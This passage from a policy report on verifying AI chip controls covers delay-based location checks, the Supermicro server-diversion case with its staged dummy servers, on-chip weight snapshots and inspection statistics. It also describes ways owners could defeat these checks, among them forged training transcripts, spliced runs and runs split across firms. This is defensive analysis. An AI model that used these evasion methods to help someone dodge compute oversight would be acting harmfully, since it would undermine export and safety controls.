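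The verifier can reduce false alarms by trying many times and keeping the fastest answer. If half of a chip's answers are fast enough, and each attempt is independent, all ten attempts would fail in only about one test in a thousand. Repetition won't help if every message passes through a slow gateway. With 100,000 chips on the register, a 1 percent failure rate would still leave 1,000 chips to follow up. The verifier should therefore measure each site's normal delay soon after installation, preferably during a visit.

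An owner might also slow the answers deliberately. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that this produces a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the entire globe. A smuggler can use delay to make the result useless, but not to make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it were in Malaysia. A site whose answers suddenly become useless is a good candidate for a visit.

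A stolen key would do much more damage. A small computer in Kuala Lumpur that held the key could answer quickly every day while the real chip ran in China. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told AI Frontiers that the key sits directly on Nvidia's chips and is very difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialized tools. That is probably not worthwhile for a single $40,000 chip, but it would be if the same weakness worked on every chip of that model. More timing tests would not reveal the theft, because the false answers would pass each time. The speed test might reveal it, and a visit would too.

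A chip without power can't respond, so a verifier can't tell a spare in a Johor storeroom from a chip running in Shenzhen with no connection to the landmarks. The verifier should record chips that don't respond as unconfirmed and, as with new deliveries, set a deadline for a response or a visit. Otherwise an owner could avoid every delay check by claiming that the chips were in storage.

### Nvidia's software and the dispute over location checks

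Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already reports where some customers' chips are. Before relying on the tool, a government would need to know how it determines a chip's location. An owner could easily disguise an internet address, but not a timed signature, by routing traffic through another country. The government would also need a way to test the results independently of Nvidia.

There is still little public evidence for delay-based checks on AI chips. Transformer describes a successful demonstration on H100s that used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, but gives no measured error. The demonstration supports the claim that existing chips can respond to such a challenge, but it doesn't show how often a hundred thousand chips on ordinary networks would respond too late, which would determine how many inspectors a verifier needs. AI Frontiers cites earlier research indicating that fewer than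 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

Supporters and opponents also disagree about how soon the checks could start. Opponents say that major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years, while the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have allowed only 180 days. Petrie replies that Nvidia's own documents show the necessary key is already in the processors. If so, the company needs only a firmware update. IAPS researchers thought the update might cost less than $1 million and the whole system might take six months. The H100 demonstration supports Petrie's claim about the hardware, but much work would remain to turn it into a service that works at customers' sites worldwide.

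Supporters have a fairly strong case on privacy. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal nothing about the customer's work or the chip's exact location. An answer that takes 10 milliseconds, for example, places the chip only within a circle 3,000 kilometers across. But a landmark in the same city would narrow the circle considerably, and a log of every answer would show when an owner switches chips on. The system's privacy would therefore depend on who keeps the logs and for how long.

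Security concerns are harder to settle. Critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a US government plan of the 1990s that would have built a backdoor into encrypted communications. A delay check differs in that it gives nobody access to the data on the chip, but a foreign customer would still have to install firmware written to satisfy the US government and trust that it contained nothing else. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, the company said they had no kill switches or backdoors and called such features a bad idea. Transformer notes that delay checks need neither.

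That reply holds only if the checks do nothing more than measure location. AI Frontiers also mentions geofencing, in which a chip would shut down or slow down outside its permitted area. This would be a kill switch, and a slow network could trigger it on a lawful customer's machines. If governments want foreign buyers to accept location checks, they should keep them separate from geofencing and let outside experts examine the firmware.

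Chip companies also worry about sales. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology lobby group, asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before passing what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements. Customers who disliked American tracking might turn to Huawei, although Transformer judged Huawei's chips to be far behind at the time. Supporters think the checks could increase exports, because Washington might approve sales to countries it would otherwise consider too risky. Neither side has much evidence for its forecast. In November 2026 Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence for some foreign cloud providers, which suggests the company no longer considers location reporting commercially impossible.

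Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned in 2025 that the US government might soon stop caring about restricting China's access to chips, in which case the checks would no longer make sense. The BIS rule of November 2026 is evidence that it still cares.

### The Supermicro case

A criminal case in New York provides the most detailed public account of how an ownership check can fail. In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro): Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, its summary of the charges,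 states that every fact in the indictment is an allegation. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the three had deceived the company, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be the end user. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan. After delivery to Company-1, a logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. New US export restrictions were due on May 13, and *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to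 China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a message in which Liaw urged a Company-1 executive to speed up before that date.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and began audits. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases. For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor who worked for Supermicro.

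A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for it by filling Company-1's warehouses with dummies, non-working replicas of Supermicro servers. Gerut reports hundreds of them, while the U.S. Department of Justice reports thousands over the whole scheme. Sun expected to need about 100 people for the work, along with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus from the hotel. One of the compliance auditors wasn't there for the inspection. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports the allegation that this auditor was being entertained at Company-1's expense while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers.

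The audit counted 2,107 servers in three warehouses. EconoTimes attributes the figure to the compliance team's records, while Gerut attributes it to a text message from Sun to Liaw. Liaw allegedly replied that it was spectacular and placed new orders within days.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent one of its own officers. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies again, loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the work, in a recording that EconoTimes dates to December 18, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions under the name "Michael" and claimed to work for Company-1's law firm.

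Sun has since pleaded guilty. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported the plea on October 10, 2026. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement November 12, which is hard to reconcile with the October reports. Under the agreement, Sun must testify if prosecutors ask. The court is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027.

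Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Sun's plea doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did. The Tom's Hardware article *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave November 2, 2026, as the start of Liaw's trial, but by December 1 EconoTimes listed his court date as May 3, 2027. Chang remains at large.

### What would have exposed the dummies

If the allegations are true, the auditors in August 2025 could have discovered the deception by switching on a single dummy. They would not have needed to assume that every server was fake. Suppose that only a tenth of the 2,107 units, or 211, were replicas. The chance that 29 randomly chosen units include at least one is

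1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95.3%

If half of the 2,107 servers were replicas, five tests would be enough for the same confidence. A count would come to 2,107 in either case, because it would include the replicas.

At half an hour per server, one team could unpack and test 29 servers in about two days, which is far less work than the alleged staging. But if only 21 units, or 1 percent, had been replicas, the auditors would have had to test about 280 to find at least one with the same confidence.

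Paper records could have raised doubts before anyone opened a box. At $40,000 a chip, 2,107 eight-chip servers would be worth about $670 million, roughly a quarter of the purchases alleged for 2024 and 2025. Some orders came after the audit and newer chips cost more, so the gap doesn't prove that any servers were missing. But an auditor with a complete list of deliveries could have asked where the rest of the servers were. The chips in the 2,107 servers would have needed nearly 12 megawatts at full load. The operator of a data center named in a false lease could have told the auditors whether it had set aside that much power for Company-1.

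Remote checks would have produced mixed results. The photographs and videos allegedly reassured the absent auditor, but he apparently wasn't directing the camera, so this procedure was weaker than the one Avellar describes. A delay-based check would have received no answer, as would be expected even from genuine servers in storage. A deadline for the first answer would have made the lack of an answer informative. Servers supposedly delivered in mid-May 2025 would have missed a 60-day deadline by late July, before the audit, and a customer who keeps ordering servers while thousands sit in boxes should have to explain why.

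Shorter notice would have helped in August, when Sun allegedly had to organize about 100 workers. It would have helped less in December, because the replicas already existed and the recording suggests that the last relabeling took place the day before. An owner with a stock of replicas may have them in place even for a surprise visit, so short notice can't substitute for switching the servers on.

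The account also shows the risk of letting a seller audit its own customer. By Supermicro's fiscal year 2024, Company-1 had become its 11th-largest customer, with $99.7 million in revenue, and Chang could allegedly influence who did the audit. An outside auditor whom the buyer chooses and pays could face similar pressure. It would be safer for the verifier to assign auditors at random, send them in pairs from different employers, and have the chips send their signed answers straight to its headquarters. If an auditor accepted entertainment and the tests were skipped, headquarters could tell from the missing signatures.

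Visiting all three warehouses at the same time would have prevented anyone from trucking the same dummies from one count to the next, which would have mattered if there were fewer dummies than missing servers. Nobody has alleged that dummies were moved this way, but they allegedly appeared twice, in August and again in December with different stickers. If the August auditors had put numbered seals on the units and shared the list with BIS, the officer in December could have noticed that a server's serial number had changed since the summer.

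## Checking what the chips were used for

Even chips that never leave their registered racks can be used to break a rule on training. Suppose the limit for a single run is 10²⁶ operations. Shavit assumes that an H100 does 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, 3,171 H100s would reach the limit in a year.

Shavit's inspector looks for such a run afterward by comparing the weight snapshots the chip saved with the full record the owner must keep of every training run.

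### What the chip saves

A neural network consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step. A large network has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a part of them, called a shard. The values in a shard depend on all the data and settings used so far in training. Two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same shard, so a shard can identify the run that produced it.

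The firmware takes a weight snapshot in four steps:

1. At a random moment, it briefly freezes the chip.
2. It copies the shard to the owner's storage.
3. It computes a hash of the shard and writes the hash to memory on the chip that no other software can change. If the chip has a network connection, it can instead sign the hash and send it to a server the verifier trusts.
4. At the inspection, the inspector reads the hash, and the owner has to produce a shard that matches it.

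The moment has to be random because an owner who knew it in advance could load harmless weights just before it. The hash keeps the contents confidential and prevents the owner from changing them later, as in a hashed register.

An owner could avoid this by running firmware that takes no snapshots, so the chip must accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer and refuse to go back to older versions. It must also attest early that the logging version is installed, or the owner could wait until the day before an inspection to install it. Shavit points out that Nvidia once used similar firmware controls to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors.

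Snapshots also slow the work down. Shavit assumes that each chip takes one every ten days on average. In a large training run, the other chips may have to wait whenever one stops to take a snapshot. A run on 10,000 chips would then pause about every 86 seconds, and a run on 100,000 chips about every 8.6 seconds. If each pause lasted one second, the smaller run would lose about 1 percent of its time and the larger one about 12 percent. Shavit expected owners to accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one.

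### Matching a snapshot to a transcript

A shard alone doesn't show how large the run was or what data went into it. For that, the inspector needs the training transcript. It contains the settings and random seed, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights, saved at intervals.

Repeating a whole run to check its transcript would cost as much as the original. Shavit instead adapts proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊ₖ, which are k training steps apart. It starts from Wᵢ, repeats only those k steps and obtains its own version, W′ᵢ₊ₖ. The transcript passes if

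‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The verifier needs the tolerance ε because chips introduce small random differences, so even an honestly reported run rarely repeats exactly. The verifier also repeats the steps that lead up to a snapshot and checks that the result contains the saved shard.

Few owners would give their data and weights to a regulator, let alone to a rival government. The checks would therefore run on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The owner first submits only hashes of the transcript and later loads the files themselves into the cluster. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the chosen steps and reports a pass or a fail. The verifier can also use the cluster to count the operations in the run or test what the finished model can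 do.

A dishonest owner might invent a harmless transcript that fits the shard. He might claim that the snapshot shows the random starting weights, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would block both by requiring owners to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so that the verifier can recompute them. Owners could also deposit a hash of the data and settings before training begins, when nobody can know what weights a snapshot will capture.

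These rules make cheating harder, but Shavit has no proof that they make it impractical. Other researchers had already fooled the original proof-of-learning tests. Shavit assumes an even stronger adversary, a chip owner who knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on the fake than on the run itself. He suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that an owner can't be sure a fake will pass.

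### Shavit's equation

The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

where

- s is the number of chips inspected per period
- p is the desired chance of catching the run
- H is the number of operations above which the rule applies
- a is the number of operations one chip does in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
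- C is the number of chips the owner has
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes in a day
- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days.

For example, suppose an owner with 100,000 H100s spends a year on a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, and the verifier works in 30-day periods.

1. The run needs H ÷ aT chips, which is 4,027.
2. A randomly drawn chip is one of them with probability H ÷ aTC, or 4.03 percent.
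3. A chip takes no snapshot during a period with probability e^(−fTₘ). With 0.1 snapshots a day this is 5 percent, so 95 percent of the chips in the run have at least one.
4. A single inspection therefore finds evidence with probability 4.03 percent × 0.95, or 3.83 percent. Call this x.
5. The run lasts T ÷ Tₘ periods, so there are sT ÷ Tₘ inspections in total. They all miss with probability (1 − x)^(sT ÷ Tₘ).
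6. Setting this equal to 1 − p, taking logarithms and solving for s gives the equation.

A 90 percent chance requires 60 inspections over the year (59.01, rounded up). The formula is the same as the one for missing chips, except that the chance that a chip holds a snapshot replaces q.

If the limit is H operations, a snapshot from the first H operations of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the owner might have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least 2H operations, where every snapshot from the second half shows that the run passed the limit. To get the same guarantee for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a verifier has to set H at half that number, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

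The table gives Shavit's results for a 90 percent chance of detection. GPT-3 is an OpenAI language model from 2020. The last three rows are projections of what larger versions of Chinchilla would need.

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
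| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | Too few chips | Too few chips | 58 |

Shavit's caption gives T as 30 days, but the figures fit a one-year run with 30-day monitoring periods. If the Chinchilla-1T run itself lasted 30 days, it would use almost half of a stock of 100,000 chips, and the equation would give about 45 inspections a year instead of 60. For 10 million chips, the two readings give nearly the same number of inspections.

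#### The numbers for a limit of 10²⁶ operations

With H at 10²⁶, 10 million H100s and Shavit's other settings, the verifier needs about 7,640 inspections a year, or 628 in each 30-day period. Taking fewer snapshots would mean less interruption but more inspections. If each chip took a snapshot every 100 days, only 26 percent of chips would have one after a month, and the verifier would need about 28,000 inspections a year. This figure errs on the high side, because old snapshots stay on the chip and more chips would hold one as the run went on.

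Ten million is probably too low an estimate of the world's stock of AI chips in late 2026. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023. Four years of shipments at that rate would total nearly 16 million. Nvidia's sales have grown since then and newer chips are faster, although not every chip in the 2023 count was as powerful as an H100.

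Training runs have grown too. According to Baker and colleagues, frontier development was already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and training commonly reaches about half of a chip's peak speed. At that efficiency, 100,000 H100s would do about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. These inputs are rough, so the table covers a range of chip stocks and limits.

| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Limit of 10²⁶ | Limit of 4 × 10²⁶ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
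|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7,640 | 1,910 | 763 |
| 20 million | 15,280 | 3,820 | 1,530 |
| 50 million | 38,210 | 9,550 | 3,820 |

As with missing chips, the workload depends on the share of the chip stock involved. The workload stays the same if governments raise the limit as fast as the stock grows, but rises every year if they keep the limit at 10²⁶.

### Stretching a run, spreading it or sharing it

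Using fewer chips for longer does little to help an owner avoid detection. Each round of inspection is less likely to include one of those chips, but a longer run spans more rounds. Suppose a run would use 20 percent of the owner's chips, and the verifier inspects enough chips to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If the owner instead uses a hundredth as many chips for a hundred times as long, the chance falls only to about 87 percent. Across all the cases Shavit tried, it fell by less than 5 percent.

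The opposite plan, using many chips briefly so that most never take a snapshot, doesn't help either. If 4,000 chips work for 30 days, about 3,800 of them will hold a snapshot at the end. If 40,000 chips do the same work in three days, only 26 percent will, but that is about 10,400 chips. Both runs produce the same number of snapshots on average, and spreading them over more chips gives the inspector more chances to find one. Shavit proves that this always holds if the inspector draws her sample after the run.

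Sharing a run among several companies is a better way to hide it. Suppose 100 companies own 100,000 H100s each, and each contributes about 40 to the Chinchilla-1T run. Inspecting one of these companies 60 times in a year would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding evidence. Shavit's remedy is to sample from the companies' combined stock. A 90 percent chance of finding evidence then takes about 6,020 inspections, or about 60 per company. But the verifier has to cover every company, including those it has no reason to suspect. This is hardest when a government organizes the sharing and also decides which companies the inspectors may enter.

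### How many inspectors this would take

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover the whole world, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10²⁵ operations per run. A 90 percent chance of detecting a run over the limit within 30 days of its end would then take about 232,000 inspections a year. He expected each inspector to do at least 1,000 a year.

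A thousand chips a year is four or five per working day. That seems reasonable if owners send chips to a central site, but optimistic if inspectors travel to each chip. The estimate also leaves out the staff of the trusted clusters, who might have more work than the inspectors. At one snapshot every ten days, each chip has about three from the past month, so 232,000 inspections would turn up almost 700,000 snapshots. Owners must explain even the snapshots from small runs, because inspectors can't tell from a shard how large the run was. Many snapshots would share a transcript, which would reduce the work considerably.

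The limit affects staffing more than anything else. With 10 million H100s and a limit of 10²⁶, eight inspectors could do the 7,640 inspections.

### Whether chips can keep such a log

No AI chip on the market appears to take snapshots of model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium in 2025 and estimated that it would take one to five years. It also described logging as worth trying on existing chips.

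Baker and colleagues doubt that the log would be safe from a determined government. They report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable features in 2024 alone. The experts they interviewed often recommended reserving a separate region of the chip for security functions, which Nvidia's AI chips lack. Some flaws are in the hardware, where no update can fix them, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

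Shavit also expected attacks on the chips, and relied on inspectors to find the physical damage that most of these attacks leave. That may work against a company, but an attack through a software flaw leaves no physical damage. If such an attack let an owner switch off the log on every chip, inspecting a larger sample would not help.

#### Measuring the chips from outside

Much of the newer research therefore tries to detect training without relying on the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a GPU's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to permitted work, which was idling and inference (running a finished model). The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When he alternated hidden training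 with inference, it caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. The method distinguishes training from inference but does not distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, so it suits a data center that has promised to do no training at all.

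A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for the regular rhythm that training gives to a building's power use. But the detector was tested on simulated data because real measurements weren't available, so the results are weaker evidence than Kimpson's. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses a chip's response times and memory delays to estimate how busy it is, without trusted firmware. This could show that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but it wouldn't identify the AI model running on it.

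A verifier could also record what goes in and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all this traffic. The owner would later have to show that the declared work produces the same traffic. Storing the traffic itself instead of hashes would be impractical, because a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

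The most direct evidence of compliance with a limit on operations would be a running total of them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a separate processor beside each AI chip that attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result. The receipt records how much computation went into that result, and the next processor adds its own. A verifier could follow the receipts back to the random starting weights and add up the operations. The processors would have to track each contribution closely to avoid counting it twice.

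#### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues also consider comparing the hours that chips were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken. Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and the owner declares work totaling 9 × 10²⁴ operations. At half of peak speed, an H100 does 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the declared work takes 5 million chip-hours. The owner would then have to explain the other 2.2 million chip-hours.

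The weakness of this check is that it depends on an assumed speed. If the chips really ran at 35 percent of their peak, the same work would take about 7.1 million chip-hours, and almost none would be unaccounted for. An honest owner with inefficient software could therefore look guilty, and a cheating owner could use inefficient software to explain away the hours spent on a hidden run. Baker and colleagues say that utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the hardware and the task. They suggest using speeds that others have achieved on similar work, and helping slow owners to reach them.

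### Whether transcripts can be verified

Researchers have made more progress on transcripts than on chips. Part of Shavit's difficulty was that training doesn't repeat exactly, so the test has to allow some mismatch, which a cheat could exploit. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports removing this randomness with a more predictable form of arithmetic. In its tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the system repeated all 2,100 steps bit for bit, and accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training. These were fine-tuning runs, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further, and they were tiny compared with a frontier run. *OVIG* (2026) still describes exact repetition as difficult in training software optimized for speed.

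*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a short fingerprint of the weights at every training step and repeats a random selection of steps. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In a run with 2 billion, training took up to 19 percent longer and used up to 11 percent more memory. The added time is close to the 20 percent overhead that Shavit thought owners would resist. They designed the method to make research papers trustworthy, and its practical form relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with a disguised program running on his own computer. A government checking a rival probably wouldn't accept that assumption, though a journal might.

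A mathematical proof of the whole run would remove the need for such trust. In a zero-knowledge proof, the owner proves that a computation was correct without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is much harder for training than for inference because training takes a long time and each step depends on the ones before. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each training step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about a day per step.

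For now, verifiers would have to rely on spot checks, and Baker and colleagues list several ways to defeat them. An owner could join the records of two different runs. If a transcript of 1,000 segments had one such join, a verifier who repeated ten segments would have a 1 percent chance of picking the false one. Testing every segment for sudden jumps in the weights works better and takes little compute. An owner could also submit "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data, so the verifier has to examine the code as well. These defenses are rules of thumb with limited testing, and someone may find an attack that gets past them.

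Treaty proposals reflect this uncertainty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight earlier works on international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include cryptographic proof of training, and only three include rerunning declared work.

### Exempt chips, scattered sites and newer kinds of training

Shavit concedes that some chips would need an exemption. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and he knows of no simple way to distinguish these from AI training. He also wants to exempt teaching and small research projects. But even a small exemption could allow a very large training run. If 1 percent of 10 million H100s were exempt, those 100,000 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at full speed. The exemption is only safe if the chips can't work together, and Shavit leaves open how an inspector could later confirm how they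 were connected.

Baker and colleagues would rather check the scientific work than exempt it. A verifier could repeat part of a physics simulation between two saved states, much as it repeats part of a training run. Owners could also move such work to other types of chips. Neither approach covers chips that the verifier doesn't monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a developer could do forbidden research on a secret cluster and use the results for a large run on monitored chips, where the computation might look ordinary.

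Spreading a training run over several data centers is less of a problem for Shavit's scheme, because the inspector randomly selects chips rather than buildings. Each site could still declare its share as a separate small run, but the transcripts should reveal this. If the sites exchange updates, the weights at one site depend partly on data processed at the others, so a transcript that lists only that site's data won't reproduce its weight snapshot. However, the verifier has to test transcripts from all the sites by the same standard, which is difficult if the sites are in countries with different inspectors.

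Reinforcement learning is harder to verify. In this kind of training, which has become more important since 2023, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The model generates the data during the run, so the owner can't deposit a hash of them beforehand. Baker and colleagues add that the verifier also can't require the data to be in random order, which is one of the better defenses against false transcripts.

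Much of the computing also goes into generating the attempts, which looks like ordinary inference. If three-quarters of the chips did this and their snapshots gave no evidence of training, the verifier would need about 30,600 inspections instead of 7,640. The verifier can avoid this increase by demanding a training history for every model it finds in a chip's memory, including models that are only answering questions. The rule would also have to specify whether the operations used to generate attempts count toward the limit. Otherwise an owner could leave them out of its total and stay below 10²⁶ while using several times as much computing.

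### What a verifier could check now

Avellar's guide, which covers only methods that could work within about a year, doesn't include any inspection of computation. Its check on end use compares a customer's stated plans with public records of its business. This might catch a property company that claims to train language models, but not a real AI company that trains a larger model than it admits.

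Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programs could also start soon, because they need no new technology. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and any of them might know about a run that is missing from the transcripts. How well this works depends on how many people the owner has to tell about the hidden run and how loyal those people are.

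## Finding chips that the register does not list

Random inspections test only chips on the register. If inspectors found every chip in a sample of 300 from a register of 10 million, they could not tell from that result whether another 50,000 or 5 million chips existed outside it.

### Where unlisted chips come from

At first, most unlisted chips would be ones sold before the register began. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If every later chip enters the register at the factory, this old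 stock cannot grow. At CNAS's assumed failure rate of 5 percent a year, it would shrink by almost a quarter in five years.

Other unlisted chips come from makers outside the register (such as Huawei, if the register is American) or from unreported production. *How to Catch a GPU* says a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex to hide. Unreported chips are more likely to come from a known factory that leaves some wafers out of its reports. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of the H100's, so 1,000 unreported wafers could yield up to 60,000 chips.

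Owners can also falsely report working chips as lost or broken. Shavit suggests an investigation when one owner reports that a large number of chips were lost or destroyed. Small false reports spread over time are harder to notice. If 5 percent of an owner's 100,000 chips fail in a year and the owner reports 6 percent, the owner keeps 1,000 working chips that inspectors will not ask to see.

### Comparing totals

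A verifier can look for unlisted chips by subtraction:

unlisted chips = chips made − chips registered − chips scrapped

Suppose factories report making 10 million chips, owners have registered 9.5 million and recyclers have destroyed 500,000. The registered and destroyed chips add up to the reported production. But if the production figure could be wrong by 2 percent, the factories may have made 10.2 million, and 200,000 chips could be running without appearing in any record.

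If those were H100s working at half the 16-bit speed that Shavit assumed, together they would do

200,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴ = 10²⁰ operations a second

They would reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days and perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs probably use 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these about twice as fast, so the hidden run could be twice as large.

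Estimates from public data can easily be off by more than 2 percent. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction in April 2026, when the group found that it had in effect counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The mistake had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.)

A verifier with access to factory records should do much better, because it can compare identity numbers instead of totals. If the factory records each chip's number and a chip never reaches the register, the verifier can see which number is missing and who last held the chip, as far as is known. The verifier could still miss chips that left the factory without a record, but counting memory deliveries would help with those. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, so the verifier could check whether their deliveries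 match the number of chips reported.

The comparison also works better for a single company than for the world. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports, too large for an ordinary counting error. It doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch allows that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

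### Estimating coverage from chips found elsewhere

The verifier can also estimate the register's coverage without a production figure, by collecting chips it finds without using the register, for example in repair shops or on the second-hand market, and looking up each one. If 380 of 400 such chips are on the register, the estimated coverage is about 95 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 92 to 97 percent.

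If the 10 million registered chips are about 95% of all chips, the total would be about 10.5 million. About 530,000 chips would then be unlisted, with a range of roughly 340,000 to 820,000.

The range assumes that the 400 finds are independent. If they came from 50 servers of eight chips each, and the chips in a server are either all listed or all unlisted, the verifier has only 50 independent observations, and the range widens to about 85 to 98 percent.

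Deliberate hiding causes a larger error, which more finds won't reduce. The estimate is correct only if a searcher is as likely to come across an unlisted chip as a listed one. But someone who keeps chips off the register will usually also keep them out of repair shops and away from known dealers. Let *c* be the true coverage and *r* the chance of finding an unlisted chip relative to a listed one. The share of finds that are on the register is then

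c ÷ [c + r(1 − c)]

If hidden chips are half as easy to find as listed ones (*r* = 0.5), a result of 95 percent means that the register lists about 90 percent of all chips. If they are a tenth as easy to find, it lists only about 66 percent. Nobody knows *r*, so the verifier should treat 95 percent as an upper estimate. Customs officers look for suspicious shipments, so the chips they seize distort the result in the other direction. The verifier should count those chips separately.

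### How many chips smugglers have moved

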